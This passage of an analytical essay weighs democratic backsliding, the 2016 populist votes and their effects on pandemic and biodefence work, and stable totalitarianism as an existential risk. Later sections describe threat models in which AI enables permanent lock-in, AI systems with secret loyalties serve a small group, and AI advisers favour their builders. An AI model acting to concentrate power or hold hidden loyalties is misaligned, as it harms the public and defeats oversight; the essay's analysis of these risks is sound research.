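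Foa and Mounk concluded that it was "at least plausible" that democracy was losing its hold in some established democracies. They wrote that even if later research confirmed this, democracy would not necessarily collapse soon in any particular country, but its collapse would no longer be unthinkable.

### The critics of the survey evidence

The first finding, which newspapers turned into a widely shared graph, attracted the most criticism. The political scientist Erik Voeten called the graph "very misleading" in the title of a Washington Post article. One problem is that the graph shows only people who answered 10, so an answer of 9 counts the same as an answer of 1.

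Foa and Mounk gave other cut-offs in an endnote, and the results fit their argument better in the United States than in Europe. If answers of 9 and 10 both count as strong support for democracy, that support falls from 85% among Americans born in the 1930s to 43% among those born since the 1980s. In Europe it falls only from 68% to 59%. Their figures are therefore better evidence of an unusual problem in the United States than of a general crisis of rich democracies.

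It is also difficult to tell whether young people differ because of their generation or because they are young. The survey began asking how essential democracy was only in 2005, too recently to show whether people come to value it more as they age. Foa and Mounk argued for a generational change partly because the share of Americans born in the 1970s who were hostile to democracy had risen as they got older, from 16% in 1995 to 20% about two decades later. But the survey questioned only 1,452 Americans of all ages in 1995. If about 200 of them were in their late teens or early twenties, the margin of error on the 16% is about five percentage points, so the change could easily be chance.

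Other scholars read the broader trend differently. Before 2016, Pippa Norris, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had argued that citizens were becoming more critical of governments while still supporting democracy itself. Inglehart replied to Foa and Mounk in the same July issue and was less gloomy, according to the National Endowment for Democracy's *Journal of Democracy July 2016 Issue* (2016). In *The Myth of Deconsolidation*, Amy Alexander and Welzel argued that liberal values were spreading and that populism was a reaction against them. The Journal of Democracy published their paper in an online exchange in April 2017, along with critiques by Norris and Voeten. None of these replies was available in June 2016 to someone deciding how seriously to take the survey figures.

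### Which predictions came true

Before 2016, the best-supported prediction was that young democracies would keep failing, and Diamond made it most firmly. He warned that many more could fail, including large and important ones. Diamond (2020) later found that 18% of democracies had failed between 2009 and 2019, compared with under 11% in each of the two previous eleven-year periods. The failures included Turkey, Bangladesh, Thailand and Hungary, the first European Union member state to stop being a democracy. *Global Challenges to Democracy* (Roberts, Bunce and colleagues) reports that V-Dem's count of democracies fell from a peak of 100 in 2011 to 91 in 2023.

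These later counts do not settle the argument about definitions. In *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* (2024), Levitsky and Way still complained that scholars had swung from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. But Levitsky and Way had treated Hungary as at worst a borderline case, and Diamond had called India's democracy robust. Both countries declined further than these scholars expected.

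Foa and Mounk were almost alone in warning about rich, old democracies, and they presented the danger as a possibility that needed more research. None of these democracies has clearly broken down, although the sharp fall in the United States' score in 2025 makes their worry look more reasonable than it did at the time. Roberts and colleagues report that Przeworski put the chance of American democracy breaking down in any year at 1 in 1.8 million. They think Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election shows that such calculations deserve little trust. By 2026, Levitsky and Way themselves thought the United States was no longer a democracy.

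Foa and Mounk may still have been wrong about the cause. They emphasised young people's declining support for democracy, but most young voters opposed both Brexit and Trump. Their finding that wealthy Americans had become more open to a strong leader does not explain the two votes well either.

None of these scholars predicted the populist victories in Britain and the United States. In 2015 Foa and Mounk pointed out that populist parties had gained votes in most large Western democracies since the early 1990s, but added that such parties might never govern. In their 2016 article, they cited Trump's apparent victory in the Republican primaries as a sign of trouble, but they did not predict that he would become president or mention the British referendum.

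In June 2016, an outsider who had read this literature could reasonably have concluded that elected leaders had become a greater threat to young democracies than generals. Hungary, and by then Poland, showed that European Union membership did not guarantee protection from that threat. The outsider would have had little reason to expect serious backsliding in Britain or the United States. The historical record was strong evidence against it, and the main evidence for it was a new and uncertain reading of opinion surveys. But Foa and Mounk had already urged scholars to reckon with the possibility in a 2015 essay, which also called for strict limits on campaign finance, curbs on lobbying and more redistribution. In their 2016 article, they asked political scientists to find out whether the danger was real, explain its causes and likely consequences, and consider remedies. Researchers who study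 unlikely catastrophes could have joined in that work without believing that a breakdown was probable.

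## Populist shocks, with Brexit and the 2016 US election as the test cases

A vote can change what a state does without making it less democratic, though critics of existential-risk researchers tend to mention Brexit and Donald Trump's 2016 victory alongside democratic backsliding. Both votes disrupted work that protects people from epidemics and other disasters, but it is harder to establish how much harm the disruption caused.

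### What makes a politician populist

In *Populism in Europe*, Mudde (2021) defines populism as a "thin-centred" ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and holds that politics should express the people's general will. It is thin because it gives little idea of what populists want to do with power. Most populists combine it with another ideology, such as socialism or nativism (the belief that a state should belong to its native group). Two populist governments may therefore disagree about almost every policy, but both will usually resent limits on majority rule, because if the people are united and the elite is corrupt, there is no legitimate minority for a court to protect.

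In *The Trump Era*, Müller (2017) puts more weight on the populist's claim to be the people's only true representative. He does not think attacking elites is enough to make someone a populist, so he counts Trump as one but not Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator who attacked Wall Street without claiming that he alone spoke for real Americans. Trump told a rally in 2016 that "the other people don't mean anything". Nigel Farage, who had led the UK Independence Party, called the referendum result a victory for "real people", although 48% of voters had chosen to remain.

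Mudde thinks populism is compatible with democracy in the narrow sense of majority rule, and hostile only to liberal democracy. Müller thinks it harms any democracy, even when populists are in opposition, because they treat their defeats as proof that the system is rigged.

### Shocks without backsliding, and backsliding without shocks

A populist shock here means a sudden change in what a state does, caused by a populist victory that its institutions had not planned for. Brexit fits the part about planning very well. David Cameron, the prime minister who called the referendum, wanted to stay in the European Union, and his government told most departments not to prepare for a Leave vote. A parliamentary committee later called this gross negligence. When Leave won by 52% to 48%, civil servants had to start replacing four decades of arrangements for trade, borders, medicines and much else.

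The word "populist" fits Brexit less well. Farage was a populist by Müller's definition, but many Leave campaigners made ordinary arguments about sovereignty. Theresa May, who was prime minister for the three years after the referendum, had campaigned to remain. *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2023) classifies no British leader as populist before Boris Johnson, who took office in 2019.

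Brexit also shows little sign of backsliding. Parliament had authorised the referendum, and voters elected two new parliaments before Britain left on 31 January 2020. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval to begin the withdrawal, and in 2019 it ruled that Johnson had unlawfully suspended Parliament. The government complied both times. The suspension was arguably an attempt to escape a democratic check, but it failed within weeks.

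Hungary, by contrast, became much less democratic after 2010 while the everyday business of the state continued. Viktor Orbán used a two-thirds majority to rewrite the constitution, then weakened the courts and the independent media over several years. Funke and colleagues list him among the populists who pursued business-friendly policies and presided over long periods of economic stability. A company or a foreign health ministry dealing with Hungary might have noticed little sudden change.

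In the United States, the populist shock came years before the steepest measured decline in democracy. Trump won the Electoral College in November 2016 while losing the national vote by nearly three million, under rules that long predated him. Within sixteen months of taking office, he had left a major Pacific trade agreement, announced that the country would leave the Paris climate accord, and abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran. V-Dem's score for the United States fell steeply only in 2025, at the start of his second term. By then a Trump victory was foreseeable, and his allies had spent years drafting plans for one. Government agencies still experienced the changes of 2025 as sudden, but the excuse that nobody could have prepared was weaker than it had been in 2016.

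### What populists do in office

The Tony Blair Institute's *The Populist Harm to Democracy* (2018), by Jordan Kyle and Yascha Mounk, identified 46 populist leaders or parties that had governed 33 democracies since 1990. About 23% of them caused significant backsliding, compared with 6% of other elected leaders. Over half of the populists amended or rewrote their country's constitution, often to extend term limits or loosen checks on the executive. Left-wing populists did not do much better than right-wing ones. Of the populist governments elected up to 2014, five of the 15 on the left and five of the 13 on the right significantly curtailed political rights and civil liberties.

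The fourfold difference in backsliding arose partly because populists had longer to do damage. They stayed in office for six and a half years on average, against three for other leaders. Dividing each rate by the average time in office gives roughly 3.5% a year for populists and 2% for everyone else, a less than twofold difference. But this adjustment probably goes too far, since some populists stayed so long because they had weakened the means of removing them from office.

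The measure of backsliding is also crude. It counts even a one-point fall on Polity IV, a scale of democracy from -10 to 10, yet Hungary's score had not fallen at all by 2017. Populists may also tend to win in countries where institutions are already weak. Kurt Weyland, a political scientist interviewed in UT Austin's *How Populism Dies*, sees the current decline as the ebb of a long democratic wave, as countries that democratized before their institutions were strong enough slip back. If so, some of the damage would have occurred under other leaders too. Most populists in the Tony Blair Institute's data caused no significant backsliding, so a populist victory is a warning sign, but it is far from certain that backsliding will follow.

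Funke and colleagues studied the economic effects of populism. They searched 770 academic works on populism for the names of nearly 1,500 leaders of 60 countries since 1900, and counted 51 as populists. The coding still requires judgement. They exclude Vladimir Putin because the conflict between the people and the elite is not central to his politics, while the Tony Blair Institute counts him as a populist.

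Many populists win during an economic crisis, so comparing growth before and after they take power would be misleading. Funke and colleagues instead compared each country under a populist with a weighted average of countries without a populist leader, choosing the weights so that the average closely followed the country's economy before the populist took power. They used any gap that opened afterwards to estimate the populist's effect. After 15 years, GDP per person was 10% lower than in the comparison, equivalent to losing about 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

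Left-wing populists account for most of that loss, though the economy also does worse under right-wing ones. The main sample covers governments that began between 1946 and 2004, because later ones did not yet have 15 years of results. Trump, Johnson and Orbán appear only in a larger sample, which Funke and colleagues used as a check and which gave similar results. Their estimate is good evidence that populists have usually been bad for growth, but it gives little guidance about a particular government that keeps the support of business. It also cannot measure the cost of Brexit, which voters chose in a referendum and mostly non-populist ministers had to carry out.

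The pandemic provided a more direct test of how populists handle a disaster. Bayerlein and colleagues (2021), in *Populism and COVID-19*, compared 42 rich and large developing countries week by week during 2020. They expected populist governments to impose milder restrictions and to make citizens less careful. They tested this using records of government measures, Google's data on people's movements, and excess deaths (those above the number expected without a pandemic). Excess mortality was about 8 percentage points higher under populist governments. The Kiel Institute, where some of the research took place, reports a slightly larger gap of 10 points, with 18 extra deaths for every 100 expected under populist governments and eight in other countries.

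The main reason was that people in populist-led countries moved around more at similar levels of infection, according to The Jerusalem Post. That fits the theory, but the study counted only 11 governments as populist, including those of Britain, the United States, Brazil, India and Hungary. With so few, one or two badly hit countries can shift the average a great deal. Bayerlein and colleagues controlled for differences between countries, but the effects of a populist government are hard to separate from those of the country's health system or earlier governments' decisions. In Britain, many of those decisions came well before Johnson took office.

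### No-deal planning and the British pandemic response

In 2018 and 2019 the British government prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without an agreement, under the name Operation Yellowhammer. The work needed experienced emergency planners, many of whom would otherwise have been planning for a pandemic. Almost 20 pieces of pandemic work at the health department slowed down, paused or stopped, according to BBC News' *Report could highlight the impact of Brexit on pandemic*. One of them was a plan to prepare care homes for a severe influenza pandemic.

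The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, a group of officials from several departments, did not meet for a year until 23 January 2020, the day the Chinese authorities locked down Wuhan. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, found that officials recognised the need to revive the board but that the government never went back to prioritising pandemics. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* notes that no-deal planning also delayed recommendations from Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for pandemic influenza.

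Ministers told the Inquiry that the same planning had also helped. Michael Gove, who oversaw much of it, said it had increased staffing. Matt Hancock, the health secretary during the pandemic, said Britain came within hours of running out of some intensive-care medicines in 2020, and credited no-deal work on medicine supplies with preventing it. Both men had political reasons to defend Brexit preparations, but Hancock's claim is plausible, because a department that has just worked out where its medicines come from, in case lorries cannot cross the Channel, is better placed when a pandemic interrupts supplies.

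The lost year probably did not make the difference between a good response and a bad one. Britain was preparing mainly for influenza, and the Inquiry found that no exercise in any of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Public Health England expected to handle a few hundred cases of a dangerous new infection and never planned to test the whole population. The health department had put its study of quarantine in East Asia on hold by September 2016, long before no-deal planning reached its height. If the flu board had met on schedule, it would probably have done more for care homes, but it would still have been carrying out the wrong plan.

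The Inquiry also blamed hospitals that were full every winter, a confusing system of overlapping committees, and a habit of writing reports without acting on them. Northern Ireland had no functioning government from 2017 to 2020, after its power-sharing parties fell out, and its chief medical officer told the Inquiry that its health service was less resilient in 2020 than in 2009. All four nations were slow to prepare. The Inquiry concluded that Britain would have been far better prepared if governments had acted on the lessons of past exercises. No-deal planning contributed to that failure, but the failure began earlier and had other causes.

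### American biodefence and global health

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Barack Obama's administration set up a White House directorate for global health security and biodefence. In May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, merged it into a larger office that also dealt with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The directorate's head, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left. The Trump administration said it was streamlining an overgrown National Security Council.

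In March 2020, Beth Cameron, who had run the original directorate, argued in the Washington Post that closing it had slowed the government's response to Covid. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged office, replied in the same paper that the experts had stayed and that putting related work together had made it stronger. The merger removed a senior official whose only job was to worry about epidemics, but it is hard to say what that official would have achieved in January 2020 against a president who was playing down the virus.

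Trump gave notice in July 2020 that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), which coordinates the response to international outbreaks. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, and Trump ordered it again on his first day back, in January 2025. It took effect a year later. In the order, Trump accused the WHO of mishandling the pandemic, failing to reform, yielding to political pressure from member states and charging the United States too much. Many public health experts shared some of these complaints, especially about the organisation's early deference to China, but thought that by leaving, the United States would lose information about outbreaks and influence over reform.

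The closure of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) was larger and more abrupt. Trump froze foreign aid on the day he returned to office, and by March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio had cancelled 83% of the agency's programmes. Rubio said the programmes had cost tens of billions of dollars without serving American interests, and had sometimes harmed those interests. USAID stopped operating as a separate agency on 1 July, and the State Department took over what remained.

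A study in The Lancet by Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) projected that USAID cuts on the announced scale would cause about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. About 4.5 million of them would be children under five. The study first compared death rates across 133 countries and territories that had received different amounts of USAID money between 2001 and 2021, adjusting for other influences, and concluded that the agency's work had prevented about 91 million deaths.

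The projection assumes that neither Congress nor other donors fill the gap, and that the study correctly separated the effect of American money from other causes of improving health in those countries. The second assumption is more doubtful, because countries that attract a lot of aid may also have better-run health services. Rubio has denied that the cuts caused deaths. Even a much smaller death toll would be terrible, but 14 million deaths is about 0.2% of the world's population, far below the 10% that many researchers use to define a global catastrophe. The loss of the laboratories and disease surveillance that USAID funded may matter more for existential risk.

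An Ebola outbreak in Uganda showed how haphazard the cuts were. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting effort, told a cabinet meeting that his team had accidentally cancelled Ebola prevention and immediately restored it. Health officials disputed that all the work had resumed. Uganda nevertheless contained the outbreak and declared it over in April.

### Nuclear-security staff

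The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, oversees American nuclear warheads and helps secure dangerous material abroad. In February 2025 the department dismissed some of the agency's staff during a government-wide purge of probationary employees, people who had recently been hired or promoted. Officials told the Associated Press that as many as 350 had lost their jobs. The department said the number was under 50 and most of them did clerical work. Within days it tried to bring nearly all of them back, but managers had trouble reaching people whose work email accounts no longer existed.

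No public evidence shows that the dismissals endangered a weapon. Contractors do most of the hands-on work, and they kept their jobs. The episode is better evidence that the people who ordered the cuts did not know what the staff did. In October 2025 the agency sent about 1,400 employees home without pay during a government shutdown. That interruption was larger, but it resulted from a budget dispute in Congress, which can happen under any president.

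### Operation Warp Speed and its aftermath

The Covid vaccines are the best evidence against a simple link between populism and poor protection. In May 2020, Trump's administration launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had shown whether they worked, so that doses would be ready as soon as regulators approved them. American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech developed that vaccine without the programme's research money, though the programme had placed a large advance order. Johnson's government also bought vaccines early, and Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days before the United States did.

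The study by Bayerlein and colleagues ends in 2020, so it includes the months when these governments handled the pandemic badly but almost none of the benefit from the vaccines they had ordered. An administration willing to ignore normal procedure was an advantage here, because waiting for trial results before building factories, as is usual, would have delayed the vaccines by months.

The second Trump administration reversed part of this work. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, who had long campaigned against vaccines, began winding down 22 federal mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Pfizer and Moderna had used mRNA for their Covid vaccines, and manufacturers can adapt it quickly to a new virus, which makes it attractive for pandemic defence. Kennedy said the vaccines did not protect well enough against upper-airway infections and that the money would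 go to other methods. Many vaccine researchers replied that the Covid vaccines had prevented severe illness and death on a huge scale, and that the older methods Kennedy favoured would take longer to adapt in the next pandemic.

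## Stable totalitarianism as the field's main political danger

The political disaster that existential-risk researchers have feared and written about most is stable totalitarianism, in which a regime gains total control of a society, or of the whole world, and keeps it for centuries or longer. None of the damage that followed the votes of 2016 resembles this. Early writers on the subject worried about world government, and later ones about what a ruler could do with advanced AI.

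### Bad world governments in Bostrom's list

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used an early version of the four classes of existential catastrophe he refined in 2013. He called permanent stagnation a "crunch". A "shriek" was a future in which humanity reaches an advanced stage, but only in a narrow and undesirable form.

Bad governments appear among both the crunches and the shrieks. In the crunch scenario, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world, uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, and stops technological progress. In the shriek scenario, a repressive world government realises only a small part of the good that an advanced civilisation could achieve. Bostrom suggested that a small group might form such a government by controlling the first superintelligent AI and choosing its goals.

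He thought crunches were much less likely than sudden extinction, but gave shrieks a substantial probability. So even in 2002, he took the political scenario that might involve AI more seriously than the other one. Neither scenario begins with an elected government weakening its own courts. The list comes closest to ordinary institutional failure in a brief remark that progress could also stall without a world government, since many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth.

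### Caplan's argument

The economist Bryan Caplan made a much fuller case in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 volume edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He had posted its main points on the economics website Econlib in 2005, just before Freedom House began recording a long run of yearly declines in global freedom. Caplan describes totalitarianism as an attempt to remake human nature, which requires an all-embracing ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

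Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, but only military defeat ended it. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had been more cautious abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, but their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that got out of control.

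Caplan denies that failing economies or angry citizens forced these changes. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. He therefore attributes the fall of totalitarian regimes to war and succession, and gives popular resistance almost no credit.

In his view, new leaders often moderated because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from learning this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done. But then it cannot borrow foreign ideas, and it eventually falls so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

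Caplan fears a world government because it would escape this dilemma. He expects any world government to start out democratic, but if it later became totalitarian, no free country would be left to defeat it or to show its officials a better way of life. A world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be stable for much the same reason.

Caplan thought unification might come gradually over several centuries. The European Union had already gone perhaps halfway to a regional government, and a global environmental agency might grow into a political union. Writing in a book about global catastrophes, he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could speed this up. People who urge the world to unite against catastrophe should therefore, in his view, consider whether unification is the greater threat.

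He worried mostly about technologies that would solve the problem of succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might expose secret sceptics before they rose through the party. Drugs or genetic engineering might make people docile, and longer lifespans might keep the dictator in office. He thought better surveillance would make little difference, because the Soviet regime after Stalin had kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year.

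Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for the careers charity, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, adds internal resistance as a third cause and describes how AI could remove all three:

| What ends totalitarian regimes | Caplan's view | The 2024 profile's view |
|---|---|---|
| War with other countries | A totalitarian world government would have no outside enemies | AI could give one state enough military power to conquer or coerce the rest |
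| Internal resistance | Rarely a threat, so surveillance adds little | AI could improve surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons |
| Succession | Screening, drugs, genetic engineering and longer lives could keep power in loyal hands | An AI system could keep pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death |

Autonomous weapons matter because they could replace the soldiers dictators have needed, who occasionally refuse orders. According to the profile, technology could also help the opposition, for instance by making it easier to share information.

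Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the others. Caplan replied in a footnote that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves long enough. Conquering the world with AI is possible only if Caplan was wrong about this.

### Dystopia and lock-in

Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for AI governance listed robust totalitarianism as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. Dafoe wrote that technology could shift power from the public towards leaders, "making democratic regimes vulnerable to totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". An important text in the field did mention the decline of democracies, two years after Brexit and Trump's election, but in that passage the decline is a possible effect of AI, while the critics are concerned with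 a decline that was already happening.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord treated lasting tyranny as one kind of "unrecoverable dystopia", a bad society that humanity cannot escape. He divided these dystopias by whether the people living in them want them. The most familiar kind is the enforced dystopia, which a small group imposes on everyone else. In passages quoted in the 2022 edition of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Ord cited Hitler and Stalin as proof that rulers can control an empire very tightly. He was unsure whether either man meant to rule the whole world or had the means to create a lasting regime. He thought AI that automatically monitors public places and the internet might supply those means. Because encrypted messages also help rebels, he claimed only a credible chance that the balance would shift towards control.

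William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) broadened the worry to value lock-in, in which one set of values takes over and lasts for an extremely long time. Even a well-meaning society, not just a tyrant, could do harm this way, because making its present morals permanent would also make its mistakes permanent. MacAskill gives examples of rulers who tried to prolong their lives. Chinese emperors drank immortality elixirs, and Kim Il-Sung of North Korea received blood transfusions from young people. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions in public money on longevity research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink.

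*AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that lock-in is technically possible because artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) could preserve a detailed set of goals and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years. An AI system can store many copies of itself, use error correction to keep its goals from changing, and move to new hardware when the old wears out. This is a more complete answer to the succession problem than anything Caplan proposed, because human successors cannot be preserved in this way. But the dictator must give the AI exactly the intended goals, and if that proves difficult, a cautious dictator may hesitate to give it control of the army.

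### The 0.3% estimate

The 2024 profile estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. It gives a 25% chance that AI or other technology makes permanent entrenchment possible. If so, it gives a 25% chance that some leader or group tries, and then a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125

That is about 0.3%, or one in 320, though the profile rounds first and gives one in 330. The last probability is low because a would-be permanent ruler must gain a decisive advantage over rivals, overcome technical problems and prevent every later change that might end the regime. It is also low because Clare expects the rest of the world to fight back.

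The profile makes clear that all three numbers are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus, who studies long-term risks from malevolent leaders, reported the profile's figure as about one in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the current figure. When 80,000 Hours posted the profile on the effective altruism forum in October 2024, it said it had already updated the text in response to feedback, which may explain the difference.

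Althaus also doubted that other countries would reliably resist. Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy and Imperial Japan cooperated, and he sees a loose alliance today among Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. He agreed that a single regime was very unlikely to control the whole future, but thought there might be a greater than 1% chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control a significant part of it.

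### Caplan's 5%

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5% a century, and its closeness to 0.3% is mostly a coincidence.

Caplan's figure covers only a world government. The 2024 profile also includes a totalitarian state that dominates a substantial part of the world, or one that permanently controls a single large country. The profile requires the regime to last indefinitely, while Caplan required only a thousand years. Caplan also didn't expect the risk to be spread evenly over time. He thought world government was unlikely in the near future and likely to develop over a few centuries, so his figure for the next hundred years would presumably be well below 0.5%.

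80,000 Hours has sometimes blurred these differences. The 2022 edition of its profile described Caplan's 5% as a risk of perpetual totalitarianism. Its newsletter *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) put the risk at "much less than 1%" and added that others had estimated up to 5%, without mentioning that the higher estimate covers a period ten times as long.

Caplan's estimate of the risk depends far more on the number of countries than on genetic screening. He puts the risk at 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall over the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate of 5% would imply about a one-in-five chance of a single world government. If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, he lowers the 5% to 3% when parents control the screening and raises it to 10% when governments regulate it heavily.

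On these numbers, backsliding in one country barely matters as long as the world remains divided into many. But democracies matter more in Caplan's reasoning than in his numbers, because he argues that free and prosperous countries demoralise totalitarian officials. Losing one such country would probably make little difference, since plenty of others would remain for comparison, but losing nearly all of them would remove the main check he describes, even if the number of countries stayed the same.

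In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan wrote that the finished book had failed to scare him and that nuclear war was the only danger in it that gave him pause. He was thinking of threats to people alive at the time, and a 5% chance spread over a thousand years means only a small chance in any one lifetime.

### What democratic erosion would change

Democratic erosion could make an attempt at entrenchment more likely by bringing more leaders to power who want to stay there. It could also make success more likely, if an aspiring dictator faced weaker courts and legislatures at home or fewer determined democracies abroad. It would not directly affect whether entrenchment becomes technically possible.

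The profile multiplies its three probabilities, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall risk. If erosion raised the chance of an attempt from 25% to 50%, the overall risk would rise from 0.31% to 0.63%, or about one in 160. Doubling the chance of success from 5% to 10% would have the same effect. If both doubled, the risk would be 1.25%, or one in 80.

Even if an attempt were certain rather than 25% likely, the total probability would be only 1.25%. The 25% estimate also seems low, since V-Dem classes about half the world's countries as autocracies and, according to the profile, dictators will probably be able to copy, buy or steal the technology. If some existing autocrat would probably try anyway, another backsliding democracy adds little to the chance of an attempt.

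The chance of success has more room to rise, but only a few countries could affect it much. A dictator in a small state might entrench himself without threatening anyone else's future, but one in a country that leads in AI would start with far more power and would already control one of the states best placed to stop him. If democratic erosion matters for this reason, it matters much more in the United States than in Hungary.

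Doubling is only an illustration, since the profile does not estimate the effect of democratic decline. But if permanent totalitarianism is as bad as extinction, an increase of 0.3 percentage points would be enormous by the field's standards. Bostrom valued a reduction in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives, and 0.3 points is about 300,000 times as large. The same arithmetic makes almost any work against extinction look extremely valuable, however, so a donor cannot use it to choose between defending courts and studying viruses.

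The 2024 profile recommends protecting democratic institutions, along with AI governance, research into the dangers of global coordination, and defensive technologies such as encryption. The 2022 edition did not recommend protecting democracy and mostly called for more research. Clare writes that backsliding is controversial and hard to measure, but appears to be real and is at least worth monitoring. He argues that defending democracy could make a totalitarian state less likely to gain a decisive lead in AI, and could give values such as tolerance and free expression more influence over the long-term future. The profile names V-Dem and Freedom House among the organisations working on the problem, but says 80,000 Hours has not looked deeply at their work.

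### From totalitarianism to concentrated power

80,000 Hours had ranked stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge" that it only sometimes recommended working on. Its 2025 article *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar, ranks a closely related danger among the world's most pressing problems. The article describes the probability as high enough to be very concerning, but doesn't give a number.

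Extreme power concentration means that a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future, even if everyone else is rich and comfortable. Those people might be government officials or AI company executives, and they might gain power while elections continue. It does not require a totalitarian ideology, a police state or a conquering army.

Hadshar describes three mechanisms that could reinforce one another. A small group could use AI to seize control of a government, for example through a coup. A company or country could become so rich that existing institutions can no longer restrain it. People could lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, because they rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them.

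Automation is behind all three. Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, who pay taxes, serve in armies and can go on strike. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, those reasons would weaken even if the constitution stayed the same. Caplan's dictators fell partly because they depended on other people, including party officials who lost faith, whereas a ruler served by machines would depend on far fewer people.

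Ordinary democratic backsliding plays a smaller part. Hadshar notes that democracies rarely backslide all the way to dictatorship and that mature democracies almost never have coups, but she thinks AI could make both much easier. Her remedies mainly concern AI. They include training systems to obey the law, checking them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the best models among several institutions. Defending courts and elections in general is no longer a separate recommendation.

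But Hadshar also says that power might stay distributed by default because voters, the media and civil society will fight to keep their influence, and that existing rules may be enough to prevent misuse of AI. A country that had already weakened its courts and press would have less of this protection when the technology arrived. Although the problem now has the highest priority, she advises most people to keep it in mind without working on it directly, partly because clumsy efforts could give power-seeking people ideas.

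### Whether only permanent outcomes count

Researchers can defend their focus on stable totalitarianism by pointing to the definition of existential catastrophe, which covers only losses that humanity can't recover from. Voters and rivals can undo Brexit, a captured court or a bad presidency, but not a permanent world dictatorship. Bostrom applied this test strictly in 2002, when he classed even a ten-year worldwide Nazi-style Reich as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover.

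Twentieth-century history gives this defence some support. The three regimes in Caplan's estimates together killed about 110 million people, roughly 4% of the world's population in 1950. That is below the 10% that many researchers use to define a global catastrophe.

But Ord's version of the test does not require a regime to last forever. He wrote that a catastrophe can be existential even if escape is possible, as long as it destroys almost all of humanity's chance of a worthwhile future. If that chance survives the regime, the period was a "dark age". A regime that ends is still an existential catastrophe if it leaves humanity more likely to collapse than to recover. Even a twenty-year dictatorship could qualify if it used those years to build AI systems with disastrous goals.

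Temporary totalitarian regimes can also make other catastrophes more likely. Caplan observed that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, which helps explain why Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Caplan considered this an indirect harm of totalitarianism, but added that such regimes can be very effective against dangers they take seriously.

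A permanent dictatorship would also have to begin as an ordinary one. Hitler gained control of Germany before he tried to conquer Europe, and nobody in 1933 could have known how long his rule would last. If researchers wait to study a regime until it looks permanent, they will miss the stage at which courts, voters and foreign governments can still stop it.

Even so, a backsliding government is not necessarily an early stage of stable totalitarianism. Caplan himself noted that ordinary authoritarian regimes differ from totalitarian ones, and have historically lasted longer, because they usually allow enough prosperity and foreign contact to avoid the totalitarian dilemma. Most of today's backsliding leads at worst to a still milder regime that continues to hold competitive elections. V-Dem researchers found that 73% of autocratization episodes over the last thirty years were followed by a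 return towards democracy.

That record is reassuring only if future rulers face the same limits as past ones. Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and they eventually died or lost their supporters. The lock-in argument is that AI could remove those limits. The past rate of recovery would then be weak evidence that a country already badly governed when the technology arrives would recover. If AI cannot remove the limits, permanent totalitarianism is unlikely in any case, and democratic decline is worrying mainly for its effects on other risks.

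## Competitive authoritarianism, the regimes between democracy and dictatorship

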